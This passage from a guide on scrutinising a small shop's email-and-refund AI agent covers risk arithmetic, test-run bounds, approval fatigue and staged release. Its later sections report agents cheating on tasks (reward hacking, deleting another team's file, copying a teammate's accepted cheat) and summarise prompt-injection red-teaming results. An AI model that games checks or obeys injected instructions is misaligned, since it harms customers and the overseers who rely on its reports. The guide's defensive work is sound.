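Suppose the original sketch has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that would cost $50,000, and a four-hour review catches 30% of such flaws. The review averts an expected loss of $1,500 and costs $400, so the team should do it, provided someone will fix any flaws it finds.

Each review that finds nothing makes a flaw less likely, which lowers the value of the next review. If every review has the same 30% chance of finding the flaw, the first five are worth $1,500, $1,082, $774, $551 and $390. The team should stop after four, because the fifth is worth less than it costs. In practice it should probably stop sooner, since the same people tend to overlook the same things. A reviewer from outside the team may be worth more than a third attempt by the developer.

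The spending cap limits the maximum loss to $2,000 and lowers the expected loss from $5,000 to $200, a saving of $4,800 for perhaps an hour's work. With the cap in place, the first review averts only $60 and is no longer worth $400, so cutting privileges can replace analysis.

This holds only if the team counts harm to customers. The refund cap doesn't protect the 1,000 customers whose emails are in the mailbox. If the team values the exposure of each customer's details at $50, a flaw that leaks them all causes $50,000 of harm, and a four-hour review is worth $1,500 again. The $50 is a guess, but leaving customers out values their privacy at zero. The agent needs old correspondence to understand complaints, so the team keeps the mailbox as it is and spends most of the four hours looking for ways the data could leak and the rest on refunds.

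### The Gordon–Loeb limit

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb asked how much a company should spend on protecting information. In their model, each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. For two broad families of curves relating spending to breach risk with this property, they proved that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss the company would expect if it spent nothing.

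The simplest case shows where the number comes from. Suppose every dollar removes the same small fraction *a* of the remaining risk, and the expected loss without any spending is *E*. The company should spend until the last dollar averts exactly one dollar of loss, which gives

*best spending ÷ E = ln(aE) ÷ (aE)*

This ratio peaks at 1/*e*, when *aE* equals *e*. Reviews that each have a 30% chance of finding the flaw fit this case. In the original sketch, *E* is $5,000, so the limit is about $1,840, and four reviews for $1,600 fall just under it. With the cap, *E* is $200, so the limit is $74, which is less than an hour costs.

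The limit doesn't always hold. In 2006 Jan Willemson constructed a curve for which the best amount to spend reaches 50% of the expected loss, and showed that it can come close to 100% under looser assumptions. Kjell Hausken found other exceptions in the same year. Exceptions can arise when a safeguard works only once it is complete. If a $4,000 rebuild of the mail system would remove a $5,000 expected loss, and half a rebuild would achieve nothing, the shop should spend the full $4,000, or 80% of the expected loss. The original model also counts only the company's own losses, so a shop that used it to set a budget for protecting customers' data would spend too little.

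### What 300 clean runs prove

The developer picks 300 of last month's emails at random and runs them through a test copy of the agent. The support worker spends about a minute checking each result, and all 300 are correct.

If the agent fails with probability *p* on each email, the chance of *n* correct results in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

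*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The bound for 300 clean runs is 1%, which would mean two failures a day at 200 emails a day. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 runs are too few to establish that.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at 200 emails | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 20 | 0.5 |
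| 300 | 1% | 2 | 5 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every five days | 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 every 50 days | 500 |

To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the support worker would have to check 30,000 results. That would cost $50,000, as much as the largest loss in the original sketch. For failures that must be this rare, the team needs a limit that works even when the model is wrong.

If one of the 300 runs fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6%. If the developer fixes the fault and reruns the same 300 emails, a clean result would show only that the fix works on those emails. To get back to a 1% bound, the team needs a clean run on 300 new emails.

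The limits themselves need far fewer tests, because ordinary software applies the same rule every time.

### Why attackers break the assumptions

The 3/*n* rule requires runs that are independent and representative of real use. The 300 old emails came mostly from people who wanted help, so they provide little evidence of how the agent would handle someone trying to steal. Adding hostile emails to the test doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can discard attempts that fail and keep sending the one that works.

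*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes an experiment on a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a simulated office. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then developed new attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tried them on others, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. Attacks written for the office also worked in simulated travel, banking and messaging systems, so an attacker may not need to know much about the shop.

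Repeating the attacks also raised their average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. The model is old and newer ones resist much better, but fixed tests still have the same weakness.

More recent models also failed when many people attacked them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, so an attacker can develop attacks on a strong model and reuse them against a cheap one.

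Clean results from a supplier need the same care. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of the company's models when an automated check reviewed their actions. The 3/*n* rule seems to give a bound of 0.4%. But the testers used 72 scenarios and repeated each one ten times. If the repeats of a scenario nearly always turn out the same way, there are effectively only 72 independent results, and the bound is about 4%. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so the result doesn't show how often attacks developed against the newer models would succeed.

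The shop's team should still send its agent some hostile emails, because any that succeed would reveal a problem. Even if they all fail, the team keeps the refund cap and the reply templates.

### When approval is a real safeguard

The team could have a person approve everything the agent does, but people approve most of what agents ask to do. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts. These users aren't necessarily careless, since most of the commands are probably harmless.

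An experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. Partway through a coding session, a research vendor replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. Anthropic was arguing for making the automated check the default, and testers with none of their own work at stake may have been less careful than usual. Even so, a shop shouldn't assume that a person who clicks "approve" hundreds of times a day will notice the one bad refund.

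People did better in a study with fewer and plainer prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of these overreaches. While 32% let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass, 88% let it phone the airport, perhaps because a call seemed harmless. The simulation used no real money, and 18 prompts are too few to show much fatigue.

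Yan also tested a design in which people set rules in advance, such as "never spend money". They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed each action separately. Some of the difference may come from recruitment, because a later round added participants only to the group with rules. The result is still a reason for the shop to set firm limits in advance where it can, such as having the payment system reject every refund over $100, so that no one can be persuaded to approve one.

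Approval also fails when people switch it off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and flaws in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. Some had both problems. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approvals may come from fatigue or deadlines, so a tool that treats them as a sign of trust could widen an agent's permissions for the wrong reason.

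*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) found in a simulation that asking for approval less often helps only if the remaining prompts cover the actions that matter. Approval also protects only against the effects that the prompt shows. If the shop's screen reads "Send reply to order 4127?" without showing the text or the recipient, the support worker can't catch a leaked address.

For the refund agent, approval is a real safeguard if all of these are true:

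- The agent can't send the reply or make the refund without it.
- The screen shows the amount, the recipient and the evidence, such as whether the parcel has come back.
- There are few enough requests to read. Four refunds a day are manageable, but 200 replies probably aren't.
- The reviewer has caught deliberate mistakes in a test.

The last condition is easy to check. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends planting wrong proposals among the real ones and using software to block any that someone approves. The developer could plant 20 over two weeks. If the support worker misses half, the team should treat the agent as if it were acting alone.

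### Releasing the agent in stages

The six agencies recommend giving an agent more access and independence gradually, and taking them away if it performs badly. Australian advice for small firms is similar. Dynamic Business' *Letting AI act for you?* reports an example from Australia's National AI Centre, in which a chatbot poses little risk if it handles basic queries in office hours with an employee watching, but more if it runs day and night unsupervised and handles harder problems.

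The shop can turn this advice into four stages.

| Stage | Length | What the agent may do | Most it can lose in a weekend | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drafts | 2 weeks | Drafts replies and proposes refunds, and staff release each one | Only what staff wrongly approve | Staff catch 18 of 20 planted mistakes and find no serious real ones |
| 2. Daytime replies | 2 weeks | Sends replies in business hours, and staff release refunds | Only what staff wrongly approve | No serious error in 300 randomly chosen replies |
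| 3. Small refunds | 4 weeks | Works around the clock and refunds up to $500 a day | $2,000 | At most one wrong refund in about 100 |
| 4. Full release | Open | Refunds up to $1,000 a day | $4,000 | None |

The planted mistakes matter in the first stage because few corrections could mean either that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them. Of the thousands of replies in the second stage, only the 300 that were checked count as evidence. In the third stage, someone checks each refund on the next working day. If two refunds are wrong, the agent goes back to the second stage while the team finds out why.

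Dynamic Business' *Six operational guardrails every business needs before handing tasks to AI agents* collects further government advice, which starts with naming a person responsible for each AI system. In a three-person shop this takes a minute, and it keeps each of them from assuming that someone else is checking the refunds. The support worker is a good choice because she will probably notice problems first. She needs to be able to stop the agent without calling the developer.

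### Is "low-risk tasks only" too strict?

The six agencies also write that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out the refund agent, which moves money and reads customers' emails. Dynamic Business suggests that a person should approve payments, deletions and messages to customers, which would keep the agent at the first stage forever.

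An owner could reasonably object that such a rule forbids most useful agents. The agencies wrote mainly for governments, critical infrastructure and industry, where a mistake could cut off electricity or expose military secrets. Their guidance also isn't entirely consistent with the rule, because it includes detailed advice on human approval for high-impact actions and temporary credentials for privileged ones, which nobody would need if agents did only low-risk work.

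The agencies have good reason to be cautious. They consider methods for evaluating agents immature, and a small team that can't measure a risk may assume it is low.

The rule is sensible if the team judges "low-risk" by the worst case that remains after cutting privileges. Judging by the subject of the work makes the rule too strict, because answering support email can be dangerous or fairly safe depending on what the agent's accounts allow. A possible loss of $2,000 is low for a shop that could easily absorb it. The customers' emails are still sensitive, so the shop would depart from the advice on that point. It should write down why it thinks the reply limits are enough, and stay at the first stage if it can't give a convincing reason.

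### What should trigger another review

An analysis can go out of date even when nobody changes the agent. In a hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks these permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

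A second hypothetical case is closer to the shop's situation. An organisation has an agent that sorts support tickets, and it adds a scheduling tool from another company without checking what the tool can access. An attacker who controls the tool uses permissions that the system checked only at start-up, and eventually reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. The organisation should have reviewed the tool before adding it, and its systems should have checked permissions at every request.

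Stanford's *Know Your Risks* requires the university's staff to update an AI system's risk level when its capabilities change, and to review high-risk systems every year. For the refund agent, the triggers might look like this, with the hours again assumed:

| Change | What to check again | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| New or updated model | The 300 old emails and the hostile ones | 6 |
| New tool or credential | Privileges, worst case and combinations of actions | 3 |
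| New data source, such as a notes field on the order form | Whether strangers can write in it | 1 |
| Higher refund limit or daily cap | Worst case and safety case | 1 |
| New wording in the refund conditions | Old refund requests, especially those staff refused | 2 |
| New purpose | Everything, including the legal tier | Up to 25 |
| Another agent or system relies on this one | Both together, as one system | 4 |
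| Twice as many emails | Expected failures a day, and how many replies to sample | 1 |
| Wrong refund, leak or near miss | The claim in the safety case that it contradicts | 2 or more |
| A year without any of these | Credentials, limits and the stop command | 3 |

Switching to a new model is the easiest of these changes to underestimate, because the developer may only have to edit one line. But models can differ a lot in how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. One benchmark in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures this across 25 scenarios. The average rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up storage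 deleted a large file that another team was using.

These rates don't predict how often an agent would cheat while answering email, because none of the published examples resembles the shop's work. But they show that models from the same company can behave very differently from one another. If the owner judges the refund agent by how many complaints it closes, a model prone to shortcuts might refund everyone who complains. So the tests should check whether each refund was due, as well as whether the customer was satisfied.

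A second agent deserves a review even if it has no new privileges. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on tasks with automated checks. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. If the shop adds an agent to check refunds, the two agents shouldn't share a record of past decisions until the team has tested them together.

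### Minimum scrutiny by autonomy and privileges

The table below combines the methods and evidence covered so far. No agency has adopted it, nobody has tested it, and the hours are rough estimates for a three-person team. The team should choose a row after removing unnecessary privileges. If staff fail the test with planted mistakes, their approval doesn't count and the agent belongs at least one column further right. The legal tier needs a separate check because an agent that ranks job applicants may have few privileges and still be high-risk in the EU.

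| What the agent's privileges allow | A person approves every action | Acts alone while someone can watch | Acts alone around the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies using public information only | 1 hour: list privileges and confirm that there are no others | 2 hours: also test 50 old emails | 4 hours: also test the stop command and check a weekly sample |
| Also reads private data | 6 hours: also list the ways data can leave, and plant wrong drafts | 15 hours: also remove unneeded data, compare two threat lists and test 300 old emails | 20 hours: also write a one-page safety case and release in stages |
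| Also takes actions with a small, capped loss, such as refunds | 10 hours: also calculate the worst case and test the cap | 25 hours: all the steps before release | 35 hours: the full review, as for the refund agent |
| Could cause a large or irreversible loss | Cut privileges first; if that is impossible, get a specialist's review and test the approvers | Cut privileges or return to full approval | Don't release on a small team's review alone |
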